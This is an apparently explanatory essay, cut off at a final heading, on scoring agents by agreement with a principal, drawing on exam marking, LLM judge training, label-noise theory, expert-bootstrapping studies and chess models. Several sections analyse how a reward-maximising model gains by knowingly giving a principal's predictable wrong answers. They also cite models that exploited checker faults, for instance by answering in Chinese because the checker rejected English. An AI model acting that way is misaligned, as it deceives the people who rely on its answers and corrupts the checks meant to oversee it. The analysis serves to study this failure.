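# Reward for agreeing with a principal and the incentive to reproduce its mistakes

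## What it means to score an agent on agreement

In economics and computer science, an agent is a person or system that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An employee acts for a firm, a solicitor for a client, and a chatbot for its user. One common way for principals to check whether their agents do the job well is to put the same question to both and compare the answers. An agreement score is a reward that depends only on how closely the agent's answer matches the principal's answer to the same question. The principal here is whoever or whatever supplies the answers that the agent's are scored against, which can be one person, a panel or another machine.

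Scoring an agent on agreement is cheap and easy, but the agent loses points whenever it is right and its principal is wrong. An agent optimizing for the highest score therefore has an incentive to predict what the principal will say, including the principal's mistakes.

### The junior examiner

School exams in England rely on a score of this kind. Exam boards hire examiners to mark GCSE and A level papers, which pupils usually sit at about 16 and 18. For each paper, a principal examiner sets the standard and assistant examiners do most of the marking. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the usual check for on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" at random into the assistants' work without identifying them. If an assistant's mark for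 a seed is very different from the agreed one, the board may stop her marking until she has retrained.

The match need not be exact. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) gives the example of an eight-mark question with an agreed mark of 6, where a 5 or a 7 would also pass, while a one-mark question would probably allow no difference.

The assistant here is the agent, and the principal examiner is the principal. When their marks differ, the boards presume that the assistant is wrong, even if many assistants share her opinion. Tom Benton (2019) tested that presumption in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?* Using 10,786 seed scripts from 724 papers, he compared how well the senior mark and the average of the assistants' marks predicted the same candidates' results in their other exams. The average did slightly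 better, with a correlation of 0.793 against 0.788 for the senior mark in science and mathematics, and 0.771 against 0.744 in the humanities and similar subjects, where marking takes more judgment. An average over many markers has an advantage over any one person, so the result does not show that a single assistant marks better than her senior. Assistants may also respond to signs of general ability that have little to do with the paper in hand, though Benton thinks this less likely. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating the senior mark as the truth.

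### Why anyone would use such a score

The boards have practical reasons, since there are no other marks to compare with before live marking begins, and someone has to make the final decision in a dispute. More generally, people fall back on agreement when the truth takes a lot of money or effort to establish, becomes known only later, or can't be known.

Forecasting is the clearest case where the truth arrives late. Nobody can wait decades to learn who predicted well, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgments. This can work. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to that task and others to predicting events with checkable outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. Matching other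 forecasters' judgments is a decent way to be right when those judgments are good, but an agreement score does harm when they are wrong, because it rewards repeating the mistake.

In other fields, the truth may never be available in a usable form. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge research proposals in AI safety, using 92 pairs of proposals. There is no fact to look up about which proposal in a pair is better, so a model scores by picking the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

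TASTE uses agreement to measure models, but developers also use it to train them. Language models now often judge other models' responses. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the dominant way to train these judges is to give a reward of 1 if the judge's verdict matches the preference label in the data and 0 if it does not. The principal is then the annotators who supplied the labels. They often also wrote down why they preferred one response, but this reward does not use their explanations.

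### Outcomes and approval

An outcome score compares the agent's answer with the world. *JURIST* (2026) describes an AI judge that learns to pick the best of several candidate computer programs. The judge's reward depends on whether its pick is correct, which the developers establish by running the programs on test cases, with no human labels. If one of the developers held a mistaken opinion about a program, the judge would lose nothing by contradicting it. (It would lose by contradicting a faulty test, so an outcome score is only as good as the measurement behind it.)

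Approval is easier to confuse with agreement, because in both cases the principal's judgment decides the reward. Under an agreement score, the principal answers without hearing from the agent, whereas under approval the principal first reads the agent's answer and reasons, and may change their mind. Suppose an assistant examiner gives a pupil a higher mark than the senior examiners did, because she notices a valid method they failed to recognise. On a seed script, where her mark is compared with theirs, the higher mark counts against her. If she could attach a note explaining it, and the principal examiner graded her after reading the note, the same mark might count in her favour.

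*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) similarly distinguishes asking people directly whether they prefer A or B from asking which they prefer in light of an argument. Its main proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who could reach correct answers she would not have found alone. But a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed may reward the debater who confirms it, and end up further from the truth than when she started.

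Experts can change their answers when they hear each other's reasons. For the TASTE labels, researchers scored proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with a filter for strong confidence, raised agreement with researchers outside the pair from 53% to 68%. When two experts relabelled a dataset for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), they discussed the examples on which they differed and then agreed on nearly all of them. Agreement after a discussion can mean that one side gave in, but some of the disagreements in TASTE arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and in those cases the revision was plainly an improvement.

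### What counts as a mistake

Here, a mistake is an answer from the principal that is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on what the principal answered. Let P(x) be the principal's answer to question x, and let S(x) be the set of acceptable answers. P(x) is a mistake if it lies outside S(x) and S(x) would have been the same had the principal answered differently. A correct disagreement is then a case where the agent's answer lies inside S(x) and the principal's lies outside it.

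S(x) has to be a set because an essay can have more than one reasonable mark. Factual errors are easier to judge: if the principal examiner adds 7 and 6 and writes 14, she is wrong. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* (2016) defines a "Marking Error" as a mark that an examiner could not reasonably have given on the evidence and the criteria. It adds that on questions that call for academic judgment, two trained examiners will often give different marks without either making a mistake. If 5, 6 and 7 are all reasonable, an assistant who gives 7 where her senior gave 6 has differed from her without correcting her. Seeding allows for this only roughly, through the tolerance band. *Marking consistency metrics* acknowledges that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark and that the system does not capture the others.

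A choice that the principal would take back on reflection is a mistake. The standard here is the principal's own considered view, which is independent of the answer in question because it would be the same whichever answer the principal gave first. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, labelled whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if no one who had given it still stood by any of their reasons for it.

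The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations and did not uphold the rest, about one in nine. One annotator took a sentence about newspaper inserts costing "as low as 5 or 6 cents" to imply that they can cost as much as $5, and later withdrew the label. With the errors removed, each item still had an average of 1.5 different labels, as one would expect if S(x) often holds more than one answer.

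This test works only if reflection leads the principal to a stable view. If a principal would reach opposite views after talking to different colleagues, there may be no considered view against which to call the first answer a mistake. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium, roughly what a person would conclude with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats it as a target but doubts that it is well defined for real people.

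Matters of taste are different because the principal's preference determines the right answer. If a client prefers green wallpaper, green is right, and if she had preferred blue, blue would have been right. She can misspeak or point at the wrong roll, but her preference itself cannot be mistaken while her decorator's is correct. Despite its name, TASTE is not a pure case of this, because a preference between research proposals depends partly on whether a technique will work, and researchers can be wrong about that.

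That leaves decisions that are right because the principal has the authority to make them. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (Tallarita, 2026) retells a baseball story about three umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If the third umpire were right about his job, he could never make a bad call. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined such a game and called it "scorer's discretion". An assistant in that game could do no better than predict the scorer.

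Tallarita argues that real baseball is not such a game. In the 1956 World Series, the umpire Babe Pinelli called a third strike on Dale Mitchell, which gave the Yankees' pitcher, Don Larsen, a perfect game. According to one historian, nearly all the Yankees with a good view thought the pitch was outside the strike zone. Mitchell was still out, and people still argue over whether he should have been. Pinelli's authority made the call final, but it didn't make it correct. Authority makes an answer correct only when there is no fact to get right apart from the decision itself, as when a chairwoman picks the date of the next meeting.

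When taste or authority completely settles a question, there may be nothing for the principal to get wrong. Agreement is the right score for such questions because the principal's answer is what the agent should produce. Problems arise when S(x) can differ from P(x).

### Four cases

On a yes/no question with one right answer, an agreement score gives the agent 1 point if its answer matches the principal's and 0 otherwise. An outcome score gives it 1 point if its answer is right.

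| Agent | Principal | Answers match? | Agreement score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong (a correct disagreement) | No | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The two scores are equal when the principal is right and, if there are only two possible answers, opposite when the principal is wrong. An agent that corrects its principal gets the same 0 as an agent that blunders, so a board that looks only at agreement scores cannot tell an assistant who has become more accurate than her senior from one who is making mistakes. With more than two possible answers, the agent and principal can be wrong in different ways, and the agent then gets 0, because an error is rewarded only if it matches the principal's.

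### The argument in steps

For yes/no questions the argument runs from six premises to two conclusions.

1. The agent's reward depends only on how closely its answers match the principal's answers to the same questions.
2. The principal makes mistakes on some of those questions.
3. The agent can foresee some of the mistakes. Before it answers, it can tell that the principal will probably be wrong, and in which direction.
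4. The agent ends up with the policy that earns the highest expected reward, whether by choice or because training shapes it that way.
5. The agent keeps to that policy on questions that nobody checks.
6. The agent can foresee all of the principal's mistakes, on checked and unchecked questions alike.

It follows from premises 1 to 5 (conclusion A) that the agent copies the principal's mistakes when it foresees them. It gives the principal's wrong answer even if it knows the right one.

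Conclusion B, which also needs premise 6: performance is capped. The agent is right no more often than its principal.

Some of these premises are ordinary, as the examiners show. An assistant examiner cannot tell seeds from live scripts, so if she marks to please her senior, she has to do it on every script (premise 5). Her training beforehand is meant to teach her how the principal examiner marks, and it could teach her the principal examiner's quirks along with the mark scheme (premise 3). Some AI models pick up similar cues. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often justified their picks by checking which techniques particular researchers liked. This is weak evidence for premise 3, because the examples improved the scores of only some models. Premise 4 is less likely to hold for people, since an examiner may care more about giving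 a fair mark than about her score.

Conclusion B depends on premise 6, which is far stronger than premise 3. A tired principal examiner may misread an answer that she would mark correctly on any other day. The assistant examiner cannot predict this error, so she gives the mark the principal would usually give, which is the correct mark for that script.

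## The policy that earns the most agreement

An assistant examiner marks each script before she sees her senior's mark, so whether they agree on any one script depends partly on luck. The policy that earns the most agreement is to give every script the mark her senior most likely gave.

Let o stand for everything the agent can observe about question x, including anything it knows about the principal's habits. If a match earns 1 point and a mismatch earns 0, the expected score for answer a is

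1 × Pr(P(x) = a | o) + 0 × Pr(P(x) ≠ a | o) = Pr(P(x) = a | o)

This is the probability that the principal says a, given what the agent observes. The agent therefore earns the most by giving the modal answer, the one the principal would give most often to questions that look like this one. The formula does not include S(x), the set of acceptable answers.

The truth still matters as evidence, because a principal who is usually right will usually say what is true. On a yes/no question, let q be the probability, given o, that the right answer is yes. Let m₁ be the chance that the principal says no when the right answer is yes, and m₀ the chance that she says yes when the right answer is no. Then

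Pr(principal says yes | o) = q(1 − m₁) + (1 − q)m₀

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) uses this equation to study classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, when some of the training labels are wrong. Its "corrupted Bayes classifier" outputs yes whenever the probability above is at least one half. This is a principal-predicting policy, where the principal is whoever supplied the labels.

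If the agent knows the right answer is yes, then q = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − m₁. To earn the most agreement, the agent should tell the truth if the principal gets such questions right more than half the time, and give the wrong answer otherwise. A well-informed agent therefore has no reason to copy a principal who is wrong 40% of the time on some kind of question.

When the agent is unsure, however, the answer most likely to earn agreement may not be the one most likely to be correct. Suppose a strict senior examiner rejects 30% of correct solutions but never accepts an incorrect one. Her assistant thinks a badly scrawled solution is 60% likely to be correct. The senior will accept it with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so an assistant who wants to match her should reject it, even though it is probably correct. The assistant should accept a solution only if she is more than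 71% confident that it is correct. The senior's strictness therefore affects the assistant's marks even though the senior judges most solutions of either kind correctly. Cannings and colleagues show that if the principal is equally likely to err in both directions, and errs less than half the time on every kind of case, the best policy for agreement is also the best for accuracy.

### Scores for numbers and probabilities

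Some agreement scores allow near misses, as exam boards do with their tolerance bands. Suppose a senior examiner has a 40% chance of giving an answer 2 marks and a 20% chance each of giving it 5, 6 or 7. The modal mark is 2, but if the board accepts a difference of one mark either way, an assistant who gives 6 will pass 60% of the time. For the general case, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies the best forecast under such a score as the midpoint of the band that captures the most probability.

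Another option is to penalise the agent by the square of the difference, (a − P(x))². If the principal's answer has mean μ and variance σ² given what the agent observes, the expected penalty is (a − μ)² + σ². The agent cannot change σ², so its best answer is the mean, μ. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) restates this standard result.

The average answer can be wrong even when the most common answer is right. Say an essay deserves 6 marks, and the senior gives essays like it 6 marks 70% of the time and 2 marks 30% of the time, because untidy handwriting sometimes puts her off. If only an exact match counts, the assistant should give 6. Under squared error, the assistant should give 4.8, which is neither the right mark nor one the senior would ever give. A mistake with a 30% chance doesn't change the exact-match answer, but it shifts the average in proportion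 to its probability. Once a mistake becomes more likely than the truth, the exact-match agent makes it every time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that, for yes/no questions, this type of score depends only on which side of the threshold the estimate falls. An agent that thinks its principal is 51% likely to be wrong therefore gives the same answer as one that is certain of it.

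The log score asks the agent for probabilities. The agent assigns a probability to each possible answer and receives the logarithm of the one it assigned to the answer the principal actually gave. If the principal says yes with probability p and the agent reports r, its expected score is

p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)

The slope of this expression with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). It is zero only at r = p, so the agent should report the principal's own odds of saying yes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same proof for forecasts of any yes/no event. Suppose an agent is sure the right answer is no, but knows that the principal says yes to such questions 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its expected score is −0.50 if it reports 80% for yes, and −3.69 if it reports its own view, hedged to a 1% chance of yes. Reporting 0% would bring an infinite penalty whenever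 the principal said yes.

Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can do no better than report what they really expect. Under such a score, according to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". But the agent here is forecasting the principal's answer, so it can honestly report what it expects the principal to say without revealing what it believes to be true.

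The log score matters in practice because developers use it to train language models to imitate human text. A model trained this way learns a distribution of answers and often replies by drawing one at random.

### A thousand statements

Suppose a principal judges whether each of 1,000 statements about physics is true or false. On 900 ordinary statements, she makes random mistakes 5% of the time. The other 100 are misleading because common intuition about them is wrong, such as the false statement that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one in a vacuum. She gets 80% of these wrong. Half the statements in each group are true. On average she makes 45 mistakes on the ordinary statements and 80 on the misleading ones, so she is right 87.5% of the time.

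Now give the same statements to an agent that knows all the right answers and can also recognise the misleading statements.

If it tells the truth, it is always right and agrees with the principal whenever she is right, which is 87.5% of the time.

A policy that always gives the principal's most likely answer gets all 900 ordinary statements right and agrees with her on 855 of them. It gets all 100 misleading statements wrong and agrees with her on 80. Its overall agreement is 93.5% and its accuracy is 90%.

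The agent could also draw each answer at random from the principal's distribution, as a language model might. On an ordinary statement, the two agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a match is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. On a misleading one, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The expected number of matches is therefore 814.5 + 68 = 882.5, or 88.25%. On average, the agent answers 855 ordinary statements and 20 misleading ones correctly, so its accuracy is 87.5%, the same as the principal's.

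| Policy | Accuracy | Agreement with the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 100% | 87.5% |
| Give the modal answer | 90% | 93.5% |
| Draw from the principal's distribution | 87.5% | 88.25% |

The modal policy gives up 100 correct answers to gain 60 more matches with the principal. It is still more accurate overall than she is, because it never repeats her random slips. But it gets none of the misleading statements right, while she gets 20 right.

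If a developer first trains a model to imitate the principal and then rewards it for exact matches, the reward favors moving from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. Overall accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 90%, which would look like progress, but the model would no longer answer any of the misleading statements correctly.

### When the agent cannot spot the misleading cases

The agent in this example knows both the right answers and which statements fool the principal. Without the second kind of knowledge, it would have no reason to say anything false. A physicist who has known the subject for so long that she has forgotten which parts of it surprise people still knows every answer, but she can't tell which of the 1,000 statements fool the principal. On each one, she expects the principal to be right with a probability of 87.5%, so telling the truth earns the most agreement available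 to her. If she instead sampled her answers from her estimate of the principal's distribution, she would agree with the principal only 78% of the time.

Most real agents would fall somewhere in between, suspecting that some of the statements are misleading. If s is the probability that a given statement is misleading, the principal gets it wrong with probability 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s). This exceeds one half when s is above 0.6, so an agent that knows the truth earns the most agreement by answering falsely only when it is more than 60% sure that the statement is misleading.

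Acting on such suspicions can create mistakes the principal would not have made. Suppose the agent suspects 100 statements, of which 80 are misleading and 20 are ordinary, and cannot tell them apart. The principal will misjudge 65 of the 100, so the agent earns the most agreement by answering all of them falsely. Its agreement rises to 90.5%, compared with 87.5% for telling the truth. But it now answers all 20 ordinary statements wrongly, and the principal would have got 19 of those right.

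### What the result depends on

An agent that knows the truth can gain by answering falsely only if it can recognise a kind of question on which the principal gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. This can happen even when the principal's overall error rate is low, as in the example above, where it is 12.5%.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the concentration of errors matters. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. The researchers also trained a small neural network on artificial data, putting the errors mostly on the examples that should have been easiest and always using the most likely wrong label. Accuracy on the true labels dropped significantly when only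 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong. They chose these errors to do the most damage, so the experiment shows what can happen at a low error rate but not what usually does.

The agent also needs enough capacity to learn when the principal makes mistakes, in addition to the subject itself. The benefit depends on how common the mistakes are. An agent that learns to spot misleading statements gains 60 matches if there are 100 of them in 1,000, but only 6 if there are 10. When mistakes are that rare, a small model, or one with few training examples, might never learn the pattern. Language models are probably well placed to learn it, since the human writing they train on contains many common misconceptions.

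Finally, training may not find the policy with the highest score. It makes many small adjustments based on a limited set of examples, and it can settle on a policy that scores well but not highest. The derivation only identifies the highest-scoring policy, so it cannot prove that any particular agent will copy its principal's mistakes.

The incentive favors reproducing the principal's mistakes. If an agent tells the truth about all 1,000 statements, any change that makes it answer the misleading ones wrongly, and leaves its other answers alone, raises its expected score. Reversing that change would lower the score. The truthful policy can survive training if the examples contain few misleading statements or if the agent never tries the change, but the score does not favor keeping it.

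An agent that fails to find the policy that earns the most agreement does not necessarily give correct answers instead. In one simulation, Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Since that is less than half, the best policy for agreement was still the most accurate one. Two of the three methods they tested came close to it as the number of examples grew. The third, an older technique called linear discriminant analysis, stayed well short even with a great deal of data, neither copying the errors faithfully nor reliably recovering the true labels.

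They also prove that if the principal errs at most 30% of the time on every kind of case, and equally in both directions, a classifier loses at most 2.5 points of accuracy for each percentage point its agreement falls below the best possible. An imperfectly trained agent is then still reasonably safe. The guarantee doesn't hold if the principal usually gets some kinds of case wrong. With the 1,000 statements, the truthful agent scores 6 points lower on agreement than the agent that agrees most, but is 10 points more accurate.

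Trained models sometimes learn to exploit a checker's faults. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable automatic checkers, mentions models that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting English. It also finds that systematic errors behave much like random noise when a model cannot turn them into reward.

### When the physicists were wrong

AI models sometimes disagree with their principal and are right, as happened several times in a recent test in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked specialists for research problems with unpublished answers. Some specialists supplied a calculation from their notes, but more often they altered a problem from one of their recent papers so that it had a new answer. The team collected 50 problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less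 without AI. They then compared each model's final numbers with those of the expert who contributed the problem, who was in effect the principal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, according to a post by Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. The team wanted to know what had gone wrong with the rest, so they gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted to Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his.

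Chandra and colleagues write that in all of these cases, Astra's answer proved correct once the experts had fixed their own. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five models tested could solve it.

Although Astra had lost points for some correct answers, the correct answer was still its best bet, even on those problems. Imitating the experts would not necessarily have raised its score, because a mistake in someone's unpublished calculation is very hard to predict. To benefit from Karch's mistake, a model would have had to guess that he had made one and then work out the particular wrong number it led to.

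The team found the experts' errors by investigating the disagreements. If a model and an expert had made the same error, the model would have earned the point and nobody would have had a reason to check. The answers are hard to guess, so the two are unlikely to make the same error by chance, but they could if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature.

Faulty answer keys are common in this field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six sets of physics problems that developers use to test AI models. Of 308 apparent errors by the models, the reviewers attributed 194 to the question or the reference solution, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. Some of the 194 were not correct disagreements with the answer key, because the question was too ambiguous to have a single right answer. For four of the six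 sets, the reviewers looked only at questions where the grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures are weak evidence of how often reference solutions are wrong in general.

A model could learn to anticipate some of the grading errors. In one problem, about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference solution was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero. A program that compares the form of two expressions will tend to repeat this error, and a model trained against it could learn to write its answers in the form the program accepts. That would be harmless because the answers would still be correct, but learning a wrong reference solution would be harmful. Ansari and colleagues warn that training models to score well on flawed tests may reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct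 reasoning.

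## Random slips and predictable mistakes

An agent rewarded for agreeing with its principal can gain by copying the principal's mistakes only if it can predict them. If a senior examiner means to give a script 6 marks but types 5 by accident, her assistant has no reason to expect the slip and still does best to give 6. But if she never gives marks for one valid method because she doesn't recognise it, an assistant who has noticed this will agree with her more by undermarking scripts that use that method.

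The typing error is a random slip because nothing the agent can see makes it likely in that particular case. The refusal is a predictable mistake because the agent can foresee it from what it observes about the case or the principal. Training on an agreement score tends to remove random slips but pass on predictable mistakes that are common enough for copying them to raise the agent's expected score.

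Slips have causes, such as tiredness or a badly placed key. A mistake that looks random to one agent may therefore be predictable to another that knows more about those causes.

### More information, more copied mistakes

Suppose a senior examiner marks 400 correct solutions, 40 of which continue on the back of the page. On 30 of those 40, she forgets to turn the page and rejects the solution. She accepts all the others, so she is right 370 times. Three assistants then mark the same scripts. All can recognise a correct solution, and all want to match her marks.

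One assistant works from typed transcripts, which do not show where a page ends. As far as he can tell, she rejects 7.5% of correct solutions at random, so he accepts all 400.

Another has the original scripts and knows about her habit. She rejects three quarters of the solutions that run onto the back, so he rejects all 40. Ten of those rejections are mistakes she didn't make.

The last assistant also knows when she marked each script. She forgets to turn the page only after lunch, when she marked 30 of the 40, so he rejects exactly those 30.

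| What the assistant can see | Agreement with the senior | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| Typed transcripts | 370 | 400 |
| Original scripts | 390 | 360 |
| Original scripts and marking times | 400 | 370 |

Extra information cannot reduce the best agreement an agent can achieve, because the agent can ignore it. The best expected agreement is the average of maxₐ Pr(P(x) = a | o) over all questions, and adding detail to o either raises that average or leaves it unchanged. But extra information can lower accuracy. Here accuracy falls by 40 and then recovers by 10. It ends at the senior's own 370 because an agent that foresees all of its principal's answers gives exactly those answers.

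A more capable agent notices more about its principal, or infers more from the same evidence, so it can copy more of its principal's mistakes. It usually also knows more of the right answers. These assistants knew all the right answers from the start, so the table shows only the harm.

### Formulas that beat the expert

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a crude imitation of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. They call the technique bootstrapping the judge. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

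Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested it on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg could compare these ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that brought the formula's results closest to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The formula is therefore an agent trained on an agreement score with squared error, and the psychologist is its principal.

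The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologist they imitated. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the patients and tested them on the other half, they did better in 86% of the comparisons, and when he fitted them to only a tenth, they did better in 72%.

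Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician, unlike a machine, "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead him to rate the same scores differently on different occasions. A formula based only on the scores can't predict these variations, so fitting it averages them out.

A standard equation for studies of this kind shows how much this helps. Three numbers go into it:

- Rₑ is the highest correlation with the diagnoses that any weighted sum of the 11 scores could reach. It was 0.46.
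- G measures how closely the psychologist's weights resemble the best weights, as a correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It averaged 0.68.
- Rₛ measures how consistently the psychologist applies those weights. It averaged 0.77.

The formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ, or 0.31. If the psychologist departed from the formula only at random, his accuracy would be G × Rₑ × Rₛ, or 0.24. The actual figure was 0.28 because psychologists also picked up some real patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. The formula leaves out both those patterns and the random slips, but the slips had lowered accuracy by more than the patterns had raised it.

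### What the formulas kept

The number G appears in both expressions, so fitting a formula to an expert's judgments doesn't correct the expert's weights. If a psychologist gives one of the scores too much weight, the formula does too. The best weights would have given a correlation of 0.46, and the psychologists' weights gave 0.31. Their poor weights therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.15, while removing their inconsistency raised it by only 0.03.

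Most of the errors in weighting seem to have been shared by the whole group. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35. A formula fitted to these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the slips, but it had barely improved the weights, with G rising only from 0.68 to 0.72. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of the judges will reproduce them.

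Robyn Dawes reports an even less flattering result for graduate admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He studied 111 psychology students whom the University of Oregon had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated how well the students were doing. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's, and a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25. The committee's figure is shaky, because its rating scale had changed from year to year and Dawes could use only 23 of the students for that comparison.

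Dawes at first explained the improvement much as Goldberg had. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) repeats his claim from a year earlier that a formula extracts the valid principles behind an expert's judgments, provided that the expert's departures from them are unrelated to the variables in the formula. This condition separates slips from predictable mistakes. The Oregon formula used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. Because selectivity was one of its variables, the formula could reproduce any tendency of the committee to be too impressed by famous colleges, but it could not reproduce the effect of carelessness if the committee was careless on Friday afternoons.

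Dawes goes on to say, "I was wrong." For each of several prediction tasks, he had asked a research assistant to build 10,000 formulas whose weights were random except that every variable counted in the right direction. On the admissions task, these formulas had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the formula fitted to the committee. Weighting the three variables equally gave 0.48. Equal weights also beat the formulas based on people's judgments in the other four tasks he compared.

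So a formula can beat an expert just by applying sensible variables consistently. The experts' weights, which the formula learns by agreeing with them, predicted little better than random weights in some of these tasks and clearly worse in others. On the admissions task, an agent trained to agree with the committee beat the committee, but it would have done even better without learning the committee's weights.

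Later reviews found the same advantage on a much larger scale. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and formulas fitted to those judgments correlated 0.64. The 0.64 is an estimate that assumes perfect consistency, not the result of a test on new cases. The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that formulas helped more when the judges were less consistent, as one would expect if the benefit comes from removing slips.

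Formulas do not always outperform the people they are based on. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies and also found that formulas did better overall. But in one of the studies, clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests beat the formulas based on those clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17. A simple formula leaves out any part of a person's judgment that it can't represent, and that part sometimes includes real skill.

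### Chess players and their blunders

Neural networks have far more capacity than a weighted sum, so they can learn many more of their principals' habits, but they can still remove slips. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games between people. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game. They trained one network on games between players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300 and a third on players rated up to 1500. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against a chess program.

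The outcome depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network draws its moves at random from the distribution it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and close to 0 the network almost always makes the most likely one, the modal answer. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

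Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network needs low temperature to outperform the best player it learned from. One assumption is that every player is equally represented in every position. Without low temperature, the network samples from the players' pooled moves, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's.

They also prove that a single player is enough if the mistakes are random. Suppose an expert picks a legal move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With n legal moves, the expert plays the best move with probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n and each of the others with probability ρ/n. The best move is therefore the most likely whenever ρ is less than 1. With 30 legal moves and an expert who plays at random 90% of the time, the best move has a 13% probability and every other move 3%. A network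 that has learned these probabilities and always picks the most likely move will always play the best move, even though the expert usually does not.

Real players' mistakes are less evenly spread, but many of them are still slips. Lowering the temperature of the network trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

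The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above their level. The researchers think this is because a 1000-rated player is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player who makes random errors. A 2000 player understands things that 1500 players don't, and choosing the most popular move among 1500 players doesn't recover that understanding. As evidence, they found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. But none of the three networks played much above 1500, so that may have been the limit for a network of this size, which had to track the game without the board as input.

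### A hundred experts who know a fifth of the facts

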